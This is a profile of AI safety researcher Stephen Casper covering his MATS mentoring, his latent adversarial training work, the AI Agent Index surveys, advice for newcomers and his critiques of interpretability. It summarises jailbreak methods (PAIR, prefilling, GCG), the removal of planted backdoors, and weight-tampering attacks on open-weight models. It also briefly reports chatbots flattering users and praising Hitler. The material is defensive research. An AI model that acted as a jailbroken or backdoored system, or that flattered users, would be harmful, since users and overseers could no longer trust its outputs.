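# Stephen Casper's mentoring, teaching and influence in AI safety research

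## Who Casper is and how he supervises new researchers

Stephen Casper, who goes by Cas, is a computer scientist and assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He works in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, and much of his research is on safeguards for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He also supervises early-career researchers, chiefly through MATS, a fellowship program that pairs people new to the field with experienced mentors. He has written advice for newcomers, and has argued at length that interpretability research should be judged by whether it helps engineers and that auditors of AI systems need to be able to do more than send a model questions.

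A language model is a neural network that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of numbers called parameters or weights. The intermediate values are called activations. Interpretability methods are ways to describe or predict what a model does, often by examining its internals. A person with black-box access can only send a model inputs and see its outputs, as any chatbot user does. White-box access also lets them inspect and modify the internals, including by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Open-weight models give everyone white-box access because anyone can download and change their parameters.

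### Career

Casper grew up in Idaho Falls and studied statistics at Harvard, in the class of 2021. He worked in Harvard's Kreiman Lab and with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to the paper list on his personal website, he and colleagues from the center studied whether neural networks divide into separable parts. He and Gabriel Kreiman also studied how an attacker who can see the internals of a system trained by trial and error could exploit it. That work won Harvard's Hoopes Prize.

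He also began teaching in those years. As a board member of the Harvard club for effective altruism, a movement that tries to base philanthropy on evidence, he founded and chaired the Arete Fellowship and designed its curriculum. More than 25 university groups had adopted the program by the end of 2020, according to *Stephen M. Casper*, a profile in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson (Abugov, 2020).

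He then did a PhD in computer science at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group, and a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He helped write the International AI Safety Report and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of global research priorities. According to his Harvard Kennedy School biography, he has never worked for big tech, never will, and has never signed a non-disparagement agreement.

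Casper joined the Kennedy School in the summer of 2026, one of two AI and policy professors hired under a ten-year plan that also creates a technology policy concentration for master's students. He will teach methods courses and electives on AI governance, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026). Most of his record as a supervisor so far therefore comes from fellowships and from co-authorship at MIT, where he was still a student.

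### The MATS stream

A MATS cohort runs for 12 weeks, and some fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months. Each mentor leads a "stream" with its own topics and admission criteria. Fellows do a research project, usually submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. Casper's stream meets in Boston, although the program's main base is Berkeley.

MATS has published several descriptions of the stream, which list different topics. MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)* divides them into technical work on making safeguards "run deep", especially in open-weight models, and governance work reviewing how companies and national AI institutes conduct themselves. MATS's *TAIGR* takes its name from "technical AI governance research", meaning technical work that helps governments and others oversee AI. Its three topics are tools that make open-weight models harder to tamper with,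 the prediction and prevention of AI incidents, and technical ambiguities and loopholes in AI laws. MATS's *Stephen Casper* has a longer list, mostly about governance. In it, Casper offers to supervise studies of how companies apply safeguards in practice, audits of legislation, and "guerrilla-style research" for policymakers facing new problems.

The descriptions are undated, but the fellows' papers establish a sequence. In 2024 people from his stream trained models to resist misuse and tested whether models had forgotten what developers tried to erase. In 2025 and 2026 they proposed what AI evaluators should disclose, in a paper called *Audit Cards*, and catalogued what companies reveal about their products. His own interests have changed less than this suggests. He has kept publishing on open-weight safeguards, a topic that appears in all three descriptions. The University of Maryland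 advertised a talk from his last semester at MIT as covering both safeguards for open-weight systems and the difficulty of making such research matter outside the laboratory, which may show part of his motive.

According to the TAIGR description, Casper offers more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week, which would come to at least 24 hours over a full cohort if each fellow gets that much. He and the fellow refine ideas together where their interests and skills overlap. The choice of project then depends on its "theory of impact", an explicit account of how it would change something in the world.

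He is fairly blunt about whom he wants. He lists three "green flags":

- Tenacity. He looks for people who teach themselves whatever a project requires and "succeed even when not set up to succeed". His example is an undergraduate who pursues side projects outside any class, internship or job.
- Taste. In his view "almost all AI research has little to no practical value", and designing a project around a specific plan for impact is the most important single skill.
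- Experience of most or all of the project, from the idea through planning, experiments and writing to publication.

The TAIGR version sets an even higher standard, a demonstrated ability to take a project from idea to publication mostly independently. Its example of tenacity is a solo-authored paper. An applicant who meets that standard already has many of the skills a research fellowship is meant to teach. Casper's written advice, such as the "deep dive" of about 50 papers in one narrow field, is for people at a much earlier stage.

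On his website, Casper also lists mentoring for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, and for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. He doesn't say which papers came out of either program, so it is hard to judge how much mentoring he has done for them. Some of his junior co-authors came through MIT instead. Ariba Khan, for example, was there when she led a 2025 paper with Casper and Hadfield-Menell on the unreliability of tests for "cultural alignment" in language models.

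### A technical project: latent adversarial training

The best-known technical paper from the stream grew out of a puzzle that Casper described in a 2024 talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*. Developers try hard to make language models bad at certain things, such as explaining how to build a bomb, but the models often remain good at them. People keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the training. One explanation is that fine-tuning mostly hides an ability instead of removing it.

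The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and then training it to behave well on them. But nobody can search all possible prompts. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead disturbs the model's activations directly. The theory is that a small push there can switch on a dormant ability that otherwise only some undiscovered prompt would reach. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2025), Casper, Schulze and colleagues had tried a general version, in which the disturbance simply pushes the model away from good behavior. It usually improved both robustness to new attacks and performance on ordinary data, compared with standard adversarial training.

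Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted: the disturbance pushes the model towards a particular bad output. Split the model into two parts. The first, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns activations into text. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, δ for the disturbance, y for a harmless reply and z for a harmful one. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model finds a given reply unlikely. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), a later paper that uses LAT for comparison, gives the contest in one line:

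min over θ, max over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), z), with the size of δ capped

Training alternates between the two halves of that line. First, an optimizer holds the model fixed and adjusts δ in small steps until the harmless reply becomes unlikely and the harmful one likely. (In the simplest form of the 2024 method, it only makes the harmful reply more likely.) The size of δ is capped because an unlimited disturbance could make the model output anything. Training then holds δ fixed and changes θ so that the model gives the harmless reply despite the disturbance. Sheshadri and colleagues applied separate disturbances at several layers, typically four spread evenly through the network, and only to the prompt's activations. To keep the model useful, they also mixed in ordinary chat data or penalized drift from the original model on such data.

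They first tested resistance to jailbreaks. For Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the share of attacks that succeeded fell as follows:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the reply) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
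| AutoPrompt (automated search for trigger words) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (automated search for a disruptive suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The last column overstates the effect of LAT alone, since those runs also included attacks on the model's input embeddings, the numerical form in which text enters the network. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, dropped slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the older Llama-2, the method matched or beat R2D2, a strong rival defense, on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The researchers could still manually jailbreak their own Llama-3 model by posing as a student with a history question.

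The second test concerned backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The team tried to remove planted backdoors from five models without using the triggers. For one backdoor, replies to prompts with the trigger received −10.1 from a scoring model, where higher is safer. Standard preference training raised that to −4.3, and adding LAT raised it to 2.5. The paper presents LAT as a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem, named after a well-known demonstration that backdoors can survive safety training. That is a strong claim to base on five small models, none of them from the original demonstration. The team also needed a rough idea of the bad behavior they were looking for.

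The most discouraging results were for unlearning, the attempt to delete knowledge from a model. The team retrained "unlearned" models on two examples of the forbidden material, up to 20 times. Without LAT, the models regained on average 74.7% of the performance they had lost. With LAT they regained 59.9%, which is an improvement but still a weak defense. All the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the choice of layers, data and disturbance size.

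Later work has borne out that weakness. In *TamperBench*, which Casper co-authored, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, including a version of Llama-3-8B defended with LAT, to nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while leaving most of the model's general ability intact. This doesn't contradict the jailbreak results, because editing a model's weights is a harsher attack than writing a clever prompt, but it is the attack that matters for open-weight models. Other researchers now compare their methods against LAT and build on it. For instance, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a more efficient variant that avoids retraining all of the parameters, though it has so far been tested on classifiers and not on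 models that write free text.

### A governance project: the AI Agent Index

Casper's governance work includes surveys of AI agents, which are systems, usually language models equipped with tools, that can carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. In the first of these surveys, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) filled in a 33-field card for each of 67 agents available at the end of 2024. Developers were fairly open about what their agents could do, with 70.1% having released documentation and 49.3% having released code. Only 19.4% had published a formal safety policy, and fewer than one in ten had reported external safety testing.

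Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the survey as *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covering fewer products in more detail. They screened 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose agents that were open to the public, could act with some independence, and had either a large audience or a prominent developer. Twelve were chat products, five worked through a browser and thirteen were business platforms. Seven authors then coded 45 fields per agent, ranging from the underlying model to emergency stops. Each coder took a category of fields across all the agents, which kept judgments within it consistent, and another coder checked every entry.

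The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Safety fields were empty much more often than average (135 of 240). Only four agents had a "system card" (a formal safety and evaluation document) about the agent itself rather than just its underlying language model. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

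An empty field means that the coders found nothing public, though the company may still have done something. The coders did not test how the agents behave. They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so the coders could well have missed private testing. The selection rules and the fields both changed between the two editions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Staufer and colleagues still see in both editions that developers disclose little about safety and that new agents that qualify for the survey appear at an increasing rate. The survey is strongest as a record of what a customer or regulator could have learned at the end of 2025, and the gap it shows between advertised abilities and published safety evidence is hard to dispute. The 2025 edition remains the latest on the AI Agent Index website.

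### Who deserves the credit

Both projects have well-documented links to MATS. The program paid research stipends to two of the 2025 Index's authors, Leon Staufer and Mick Yang, and the acknowledgments also thank a MATS research manager. The first edition, whose lead authors were Casper and Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University, has no such acknowledgment. The records for latent adversarial training differ slightly. The paper lists Abhay Sheshadri's affiliation as MATS and Vivek Hebbar's as Astra, another fellowship, but the MATS catalogue entry for the paper lists Hebbar as a MATS fellow and leaves Sheshadri out.

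In both cases the fellows took over work that Casper had started. He had published on untargeted LAT before they developed the targeted version, and he had run the previous edition of the Index before Staufer led the new one. This is the clearest sign of his influence, and it probably helps explain how newcomers finished substantial papers, since they began with a working method and a mentor who knew its shortcomings. The fellows did the daily work. Staufer developed the new Index's methodology and led the data collection and analysis, while Casper and Kolt supervised, helped with the concept and shared the writing. On the LAT paper, the junior authors ran the experiments.

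Casper always supervised alongside others. The LAT paper names four advisers, including Hadfield-Menell, whom it credits equally with Casper, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. MATS also employs research managers who meet most fellows weekly to help with strategy and obstacles. Author notes are not enough to separate his contribution from theirs.

His admission criteria also make it harder to tell how much his mentoring contributes. A stream that selects people who finish papers without help will produce finished papers under almost any competent mentor, and neither project has a comparison group of similar applicants who worked elsewhere. The same caution applies to what his fellows do next. Staufer and Yang had already written *Audit Cards* with Casper when they took on the Index, and by February 2026 Staufer was studying for an MPhil at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.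 Staufer, rather than either senior author, explained the findings to the public in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

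## His advice and reading lists for newcomers

Newcomers to AI safety often need research experience to get opportunities, and opportunities to get experience. Casper, for example, prefers people who have already published for his MATS stream. While he was a PhD student, friends and the career-advice group 80,000 Hours often sent undergraduates to him, and he gave almost all of them the same suggestion. In *Deep Dives*, he presents it as a way to gain experience and show initiative without a mentor.

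### The deep dive

A deep dive is a reading project in five steps:

1. Survey the field through review papers, posts and reading lists. This gives the reader a mental map and helps with the next choice. Textbooks are less useful because they mostly cover settled ideas.
2. Pick a fairly narrow subfield. Casper values depth over breadth here, since someone who knows a small area well can understand it about as well as the people working in it. He also knows of no better source of research ideas. The citations of a survey paper can set the boundary, as can the work of one professor or organization.
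3. Read 50 or more papers, at about one a day. Many papers cite about that number.
4. Take notes on each paper's methods and contributions in one searchable place. The notes help with memory and with the final step.
5. Finish with a capstone project, such as a blog post, a research proposal, a survey paper or usable code. It makes the reader apply what they have learned, and it gives them something to show when they look for a position.

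A student who wants to make open-weight models harder to tamper with could spend the first week skimming surveys and using the citations in the *TamperBench* paper to define her subfield. At one paper each weekday, she would then finish 50 in ten weeks. For each paper, she could note which model the researchers defended, how they attacked it, how much retraining broke the defense, and how much the defense reduced the model's ordinary abilities. By the end of the reading, she would probably have noticed a gap, perhaps a defense that nobody had tested against a common attack. She could spend the last four weeks running that test on a small model, using invented facts in place of dangerous knowledge. The whole project would take 15 weeks, about as long as a university semester.

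Casper has said that a deep dive is worth doing even if it takes four months, and that he would trade any class he ever took for one. He is generalizing from his own experience, but he told Effective Thesis, an organization that helps students choose research topics, that he had not done a particularly ambitious one before graduate school. His career therefore doesn't show that a deep dive gets a beginner into the field, and he doesn't say how the students he advised fared.

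### Other ways to start

One reader of *Deep Dives* would choose the capstone project first, while staying willing to change it, because he finds it hard to learn things well without a purpose. He usually picks something that confuses him, works it out, and writes the explanation he wishes he'd had. This suits people who already have a question, but someone still exploring would have to guess at a project in a field they don't know. One compromise, from Casper's interview, is to use a required course project as the excuse for a deep dive.

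Classes also have advantages that he rather undersells. Homework forces students to engage, and a teacher puts the material in a sensible order and offers guidance. Few people will read 50 papers without that structure. Classes are also the obvious place to learn programming and statistics, which students need before a deep dive in machine learning.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, disagrees more sharply. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he tells newcomers to read just a few key papers for their first project or two and to rely on a mentor if they can. He argues that deep knowledge of a literature takes time and comes more easily after some hands-on work. People without a mentor can start by replicating and extending an existing paper. He has also warned beginners against reading papers for months before writing any code, and prefers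 a series of throwaway projects of one to five days each.

Which approach is better depends largely on the reader's situation. Nanda writes mainly for people in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. A beginner in that field can run an experiment on a small model and learn something within minutes. Someone who has a mentor and a research problem should probably start experimenting. The deep dive makes more sense for people who have neither, and for subjects such as AI law, where reading is a large part of the research.

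Nanda calls Google's and OpenAI's Deep Research tools, which search for sources and write a report on them, "invaluable" for literature reviews, especially in unfamiliar fields. These tools can now do much of Casper's first step and the search for papers in his third. But Casper recommends the reading partly because it makes people faster at reading papers and gives them ideas, and reading a summary may not do either. Neither he nor Nanda compares people who read the papers with people who relied on summaries, so 50 is at best a rough target now.

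### Daily habits, first experiments and graduate school

*A daily routine I do for my AI safety research work* describes Casper's way of keeping up with a field after the deep dive. Every weekday he went through a set of bookmarks, usually in under 15 minutes. He checked Twitter, where he followed almost only AI safety people and organizations, then the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. He then skimmed the titles of new preprints in four areas of computer science, and more often than not found one he wanted to open. Readers suggested a combined page or a daily email to avoid seeing the same paper twice. The routine is good for noticing new work, but titles are little help in judging it.

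His practical advice on experiments comes from his undergraduate thesis, in which one AI agent learned behavior that made another fail. He kept setting up experiments the way he wanted them and expecting them to work, but they almost never did. He told Effective Thesis that published papers had misled him because people rarely write up experiments that fail. He now recommends starting with the simplest possible experiment and adding complications one at a time. For the thesis, he chose to follow up on other people's research, partly because it gave him people to contact for feedback.

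He considers writing a survey paper the most ambitious kind of deep dive, especially if the paper identifies what a field is missing. He said that nothing else he had done taught him as much, and that he had never had a particularly good research idea without reading deeply first. An independent literature review can also help in graduate school interviews by showing perseverance and informed opinions. In choosing a program, he would put very little weight on the school itself. He would give the other members of a lab about as much weight as the professor, because advisers are busy and students spend most of their time with their labmates.

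### The reading lists

He was evidently describing *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey he wrote with Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho and Hadfield-Menell. It covers more than 300 works on interpretability and sorts the methods by which part of a network they explain and by whether researchers apply them during or after training. A later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), cites it on the field's shift towards "inner interpretability", the study of what happens inside a network. The survey is still a good source on older methods, and a student could use part of its bibliography to plan a deep dive. It predates much of the current work on large language models, including the wave of research on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's activity into features that people may be able to understand.

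A shorter list appears in "EIS XI: Moving Forward", one of 12 posts in which Casper argues that interpretability should be useful to engineers. It includes about 20 works that he thought had achieved competitive practical results, such as predicting how a network would handle unfamiliar inputs or editing a network to change its behavior. He calls the list subjective and incomplete. Because methods have advanced since then, the list is now valuable mainly for showing what he counts as useful.

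The same post contains project ideas for beginners. Casper thought combining existing tools was especially promising, because almost any method used during training is compatible with almost any method used afterwards, and very few people had studied how they interact. He also proposed using latent adversarial training against deceptive behavior. As a test, he suggested training a language model never to produce certain ordinary phrases that were absent from its training data, even when its activations were disturbed. His MATS fellows pursued the same idea with a different experiment in their 2024 work on hidden backdoors. At least one of these suggestions therefore led to a substantial project, although Casper supervised it.

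Judging from one example, his writing has not become standard in courses. MAIA's *Week 6*, part of a program run by the student group MIT AI Alignment, covers interpretability and evaluating AI systems. Its overview features work by Dario Amodei, Anthropic and Nanda, and none of its 23 recommended and further readings is by Casper, even though he did his PhD at MIT. The week does include a related criticism, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

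### From personal fit to impact

Casper's advice on how to learn has been fairly stable, but his advice on what to work on has changed a great deal. In the Effective Thesis interview, given in his second year at MIT, he divided AI safety into four clusters. He placed himself in deep learning, where people write code and experiment on neural networks. Conceptual researchers, who often have a background in mathematics or philosophy, develop ideas and vocabulary. People in governance and society study how institutions handle AI, and people in applications work on present problems such as self-driving cars. He saw plenty of room for collaboration between neighboring clusters, but less between opposite ones, such as conceptual research and applications.

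He intended the map to help people find where their interests and skills fit, and said that his own specialty had come from his interests and chance opportunities. He thought governance might be among the most neglected and important areas, but also the one he was "least qualified to talk about". He is now a professor of public policy. On his current MATS page, where he says almost all AI research has little practical value, he asks for "impact over interest" and does not list interpretability among the topics. Some of the reasoning, given on the MATS page for TAIGR, is that governments want machine-learning researchers to help work out what safety measures are reasonable, and that AI politics tends to respond to incidents.

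The change was gradual. In "EIS XI", Casper was already considering more policy-relevant work. He also told readers to judge a project by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities, because faster AI progress leaves regulators less time and could concentrate power in very few hands. In a June 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he dated the shift to 2022 and 2023, when he began to think that the world might lack good governance more than technical tools. He now divides his work about equally between the two. If researchers can make open-weight models about ten times as resistant to tampering, he might leave technical work altogether.

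### The debate over alignment research

Casper also told Shapira that he would probably press a button to halt research on making superhuman AI systems do what their creators want. The halt would cover both "scalable oversight" (finding ways to supervise systems too capable for people to check unaided) and attempts to automate alignment research. He exempts work that makes models less capable in dangerous areas, which he does himself.

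Casper argues that alignment research helps when a careful developer would otherwise make an honest mistake, but for each catastrophe of that kind he expects 10 or 100 from people who ignore good practice or want to do damage. His recent examples are ChatGPT excessively flattering users, Grok praising Hitler and Grok undressing people in photos, all of which he considers foreseeable and easily prevented. He also cites DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022 with filtered training data and strict controls. Casper has never found a community that regularly used it for sexual deepfakes. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model trained on data that included a lot of pornography, became available to everyone that August, and DALL-E 2's safeguards then did very little to protect anyone.

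These cases support the claim that alignment is insufficient, but Casper also thinks it can do harm. Companies can use it to justify moving fast while avoiding harder questions about what they are building. He also cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal consumption because people used them more. If alignment research halved the risk from each deployment and companies responded by deploying three times as many systems, total risk would rise by half. The argument depends on how strongly companies respond, which Casper hasn't measured, though he considers such a response plausible. The argument could also count against his own work, since better safeguards might encourage companies to release more open-weight models.

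Shapira puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, against Casper's 5% to 10%, and objects that there may be no second try. Companies can fix a chatbot after a scandal, but he thinks a misaligned superintelligence would be "game over". Casper expects more chances to recover from mistakes. He says even a sudden takeover would probably start with a rogue user of an open-weight model or a reckless company, not with the most responsible developer using the best safeguards. That answer is hard to accept for anyone who doubts, as Shapira does, that the best safeguards would work on a superintelligence.

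Shapira also complains that the message is getting too complicated. He already has to persuade people that AI will be very powerful, that the world should pause its development and that alignment teams are falling behind, and now Casper wants to add that those teams are doing harm. But Shapira doesn't defend the current research, and expects most of it to be irrelevant to far more capable systems. Both men would welcome an international treaty to pause the development of superintelligence.

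Casper had made part of this case in a 2025 essay, *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*. One reader who works on technical alignment asked whom he was arguing against, since practically every technical alignment researcher they could think of also talks about governance and competitive races. This is a good answer to the idea that alignment researchers think their work is enough, but it doesn't address how companies use that work. Casper would rather people work on lawsuits, legal precedents, standards and other checks on AI companies, which he admits is less "sexy" than aligning a superintelligence.

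## The case for judging interpretability by its usefulness to engineers

In 2023, Casper was still working on interpretability and was frustrated with its progress. Ordinary test sets can miss biases and deception, so he wanted tools that let people look for problems in a more open-ended way. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), the first of 12 posts, he pointed out that one database held 5,199 interpretability papers, yet a wide gap remained between the research and anything engineers could apply. He called the research "not very productive" and admitted he chose the wording as bait.

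### One standard for every method

One of the posts is a parable about two researchers who want to understand and fix a classifier with racial biases. The moral is that a method deserves no extra credit for being difficult or interesting. A new interpretability tool should have to beat a baseline, the simpler or standard method an engineer would otherwise use. Casper describes the usual mistake as grading different methods on different curves.

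Suppose a picture generated from one neuron in a vision network looks like a dog. At that point, Casper regards "this is a dog neuron" as a guess. Finding that dog photos activate the neuron is better evidence but still weak, since the neuron could be doing something much more complicated. He wants researchers to do something useful with the interpretation, which might start with removing the neuron and testing what changes. He accepts three kinds of success:

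1. Prediction: the interpretation helps people foresee how the network will handle interesting new inputs, such as ones that trigger a hidden flaw.
2. Control: it guides edits that change the network's behavior as intended.
3. Replacement: it lets people discard the network and use a simpler, reverse-engineered program for the same nontrivial task.

Casper and his colleagues had just built a benchmark for the first of these. They planted 12 "trojans", hidden flaws that a particular visual pattern sets off, in an image classifier. Nine methods generated pictures meant to reveal the patterns, and people tried to pick each pattern from eight options. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than 50% of the time on average, against 12.5% for guessing. The multiple-choice format gave them a large hint that a real auditor wouldn't have. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists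 four successful entries in a follow-up competition that ended in March 2024, one of which set a new record.

Casper was hardest on mechanistic interpretability. He said its papers cherry-picked very clear pictures of what neurons respond to, while typical pictures from the same kind of tool were much murkier. He also said researchers favored toy problems that a person could solve with a short program, although people use neural networks for problems they can't write a program to solve. The work scaled badly, he argued, because experts had to think up each explanation, and it had not yet given engineers competitive tools for useful tasks such as debugging.

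Casper still wanted people to do exploratory research, but thought it shouldn't take up most of the field's effort. He mainly recommended that mechanistic work automate the search for explanations. One reader thought this was too strict a requirement, since people could still help as long as the labor required grew much more slowly than the networks.

### Greenblatt's and Nanda's replies

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied to the first post with three possible reasons for the lack of useful tools. Researchers might have a clear plan that depends on components nobody has built yet. They might have only a rough idea that this sort of work has to help somehow. Or they might be in the field because it interests them, brings prestige or pays their salary. A clear plan wouldn't worry him, because people could check whether the research was on track. He thought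 the rough idea was very common among people concerned with catastrophic risk and could lead them to waste a lot of effort, though it might still be a reasonable bet.

Casper didn't know of anyone who had spelled out such a plan. Nanda suggested Anthropic's work on superposition, the way networks seem to pack more features into their activations than they have neurons. Researchers would have to deal with superposition before they could really understand the circuits in language models. Casper was less impressed and argued in a later post that this work partly repeated older academic research on "disentanglement". Greenblatt's own example was the Alignment Research Center, but he conceded that it hadn't published enough about its plans for outsiders to judge them.

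Nanda's answer is a good one, since groundwork can take years to yield results. But it also implies that progress on superposition should eventually make interpretability tools more useful. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the leading attempt to make that progress, and Casper later judged them by whether they had led to more useful tools.

### Reverse-engineering two networks

Casper trained two small networks on rules he had made up, and in the seventh post he challenged readers to recover the rules using mechanistic tools. Because he had chosen the tasks, readers couldn't pick ones that suited their methods. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn describe in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* how they solved the first network, which they had begun studying at a hackathon. They later solved the second, and at their request Casper and Nanda donated $1,500 in prize money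 to the charity AI Safety Support.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups and labeled about 96% of unseen images correctly. Casper's rule gave an image a 1 if it was very similar to or very different from one particular image, and a 0 if it was in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found "detectors" and "anti-detectors" for that particular image in the network's next-to-last layer. The network labeled an image 1 if it activated either kind. They checked this explanation with causal scrubbing, which swaps out internal activity that shouldn't matter if an explanation is right and measures whether the network still behaves the same way. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called the result a clear win for the field. He regretted publishing the image as a hint, because one person had used it to find the rule without any mechanistic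 work, but he was confident that the winners hadn't needed it.

The second network was trained to label pairs of whole numbers by an awkward rule combining squares, square roots and remainders. After training on half the pairs, it labeled 97% of the others correctly, but mostly by interpolating from nearby pairs. The second part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explains this mechanism and argues that recovering the rule would be intractable because the network never learned it. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

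Casper had expected both challenges to go unsolved for longer, so the outcome should count in the tools' favor, even though both networks were toys. It also exposed a problem with his third test. If networks often interpolate instead of learning something like a program, even an excellent explanation may not produce a simpler replacement. He drew a similar lesson and expected little from attempts to explain large, realistic networks thoroughly.

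### Ten predictions about sparse autoencoders

On May 5, 2024, Casper predicted what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The paper came out later that month and applied SAEs to Claude Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The predictions and their probabilities, reproduced in Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, were as follows, with Casper's verdicts in the last column:

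| Predicted content | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Using an SAE to block abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No |
| Competitively fixing a harmful behavior that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
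| Fixing a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks, without examples | 15% | No |
| Latent adversarial training on SAE features | 10% | No |
| Arbitrary edits not based on hand-picked features | 5% | No |

Casper then scored the paper against his expectations. For an outcome with probability p, the paper received 1 − p points if it achieved the outcome and −p points if it didn't. If o is 1 for an achieved outcome and 0 otherwise, both cases equal o − p. Adding up all ten gives:

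score = Σo − Σp = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper had expected about 3.74 achievements, and the paper delivered three. The three likely outcomes beat his expectation by 0.26, and the seven unlikely ones fell short of it by 1.00. This shortfall is fairly small, since his own probabilities imply about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven would happen if they were independent. His case depends more on which three did happen, because earlier papers had already done similar things and he had said in advance that none of the three would show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques.

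Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments", but he began to suspect Anthropic of "safety washing", or promoting its research as safety work without showing that it made anything safer. As an example of the harm from hype, he cited a policy memo's claim that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Readers objected that the memo came from the venture capital firm a16z, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much work remained. Casper called these points "basically fair", though he still thought sweeping claims in Anthropic's papers contributed to the misunderstanding.

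Other readers defended the research itself. One said it was important to know whether SAEs worked on large models at all, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. Another asked why changing a model's behavior through its features didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen the changes after seeing which features it had found, and hadn't compared the results with other editing methods. A fairer test would start from a fixed list of edits. This demand is reasonable for a paper about a practical tool, but rather harsh for one about whether a method scales.

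### Five tiers and a bet on success

Later in 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigor:

1. Pontification: researchers look at results and assert what they mean.
2. Basic science: an interpretation leads to a prediction, usually a simple one, that turns out to be right.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: a tool does a useful type of task, but in an easy or hand-picked case.
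4. Useful engineering: the tool does a useful task better than other methods, or does one that they can't.
5. Net safety benefit: the tool reduces risk more than it helps companies build more capable systems.

Casper placed several recent successes in the third tier, including a method for removing gender bias from a small model. He thought research had "barely" reached the fourth. His best example was a study of the chess program AlphaZero by Schut and colleagues, who found new concepts inside the network and taught them to skilled players. He thought nobody had reached the fifth. He also wondered whether he should have worried less about interpretability failing and more about what companies would do with it if it succeeded.

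He added eight predictions for the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Each required SAEs to beat relevant baselines, and the probabilities added up to 1.65. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that "the next paper" was a fragile test. A team with one good result would probably publish it right away, so the score would depend on how a company divided its work into papers. Shah suggested predicting what would happen by a fixed date. Casper agreed this was a good point and promised not to complain much if the next paper did one thing really well, but he stood by his total.

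Despite his criticism, Casper was optimistic that SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task. Nanda had set up a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether this would happen within a year. Casper thought the 63% forecast was too low and said he would "definitely" bet on success.

Later research gave him little support. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda and Shah, compared SAEs with well-implemented alternatives on tasks that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. The team had hoped that classifiers built on SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they generally didn't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, reports similar problems. SAEs sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods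 did not consistently improve the results.

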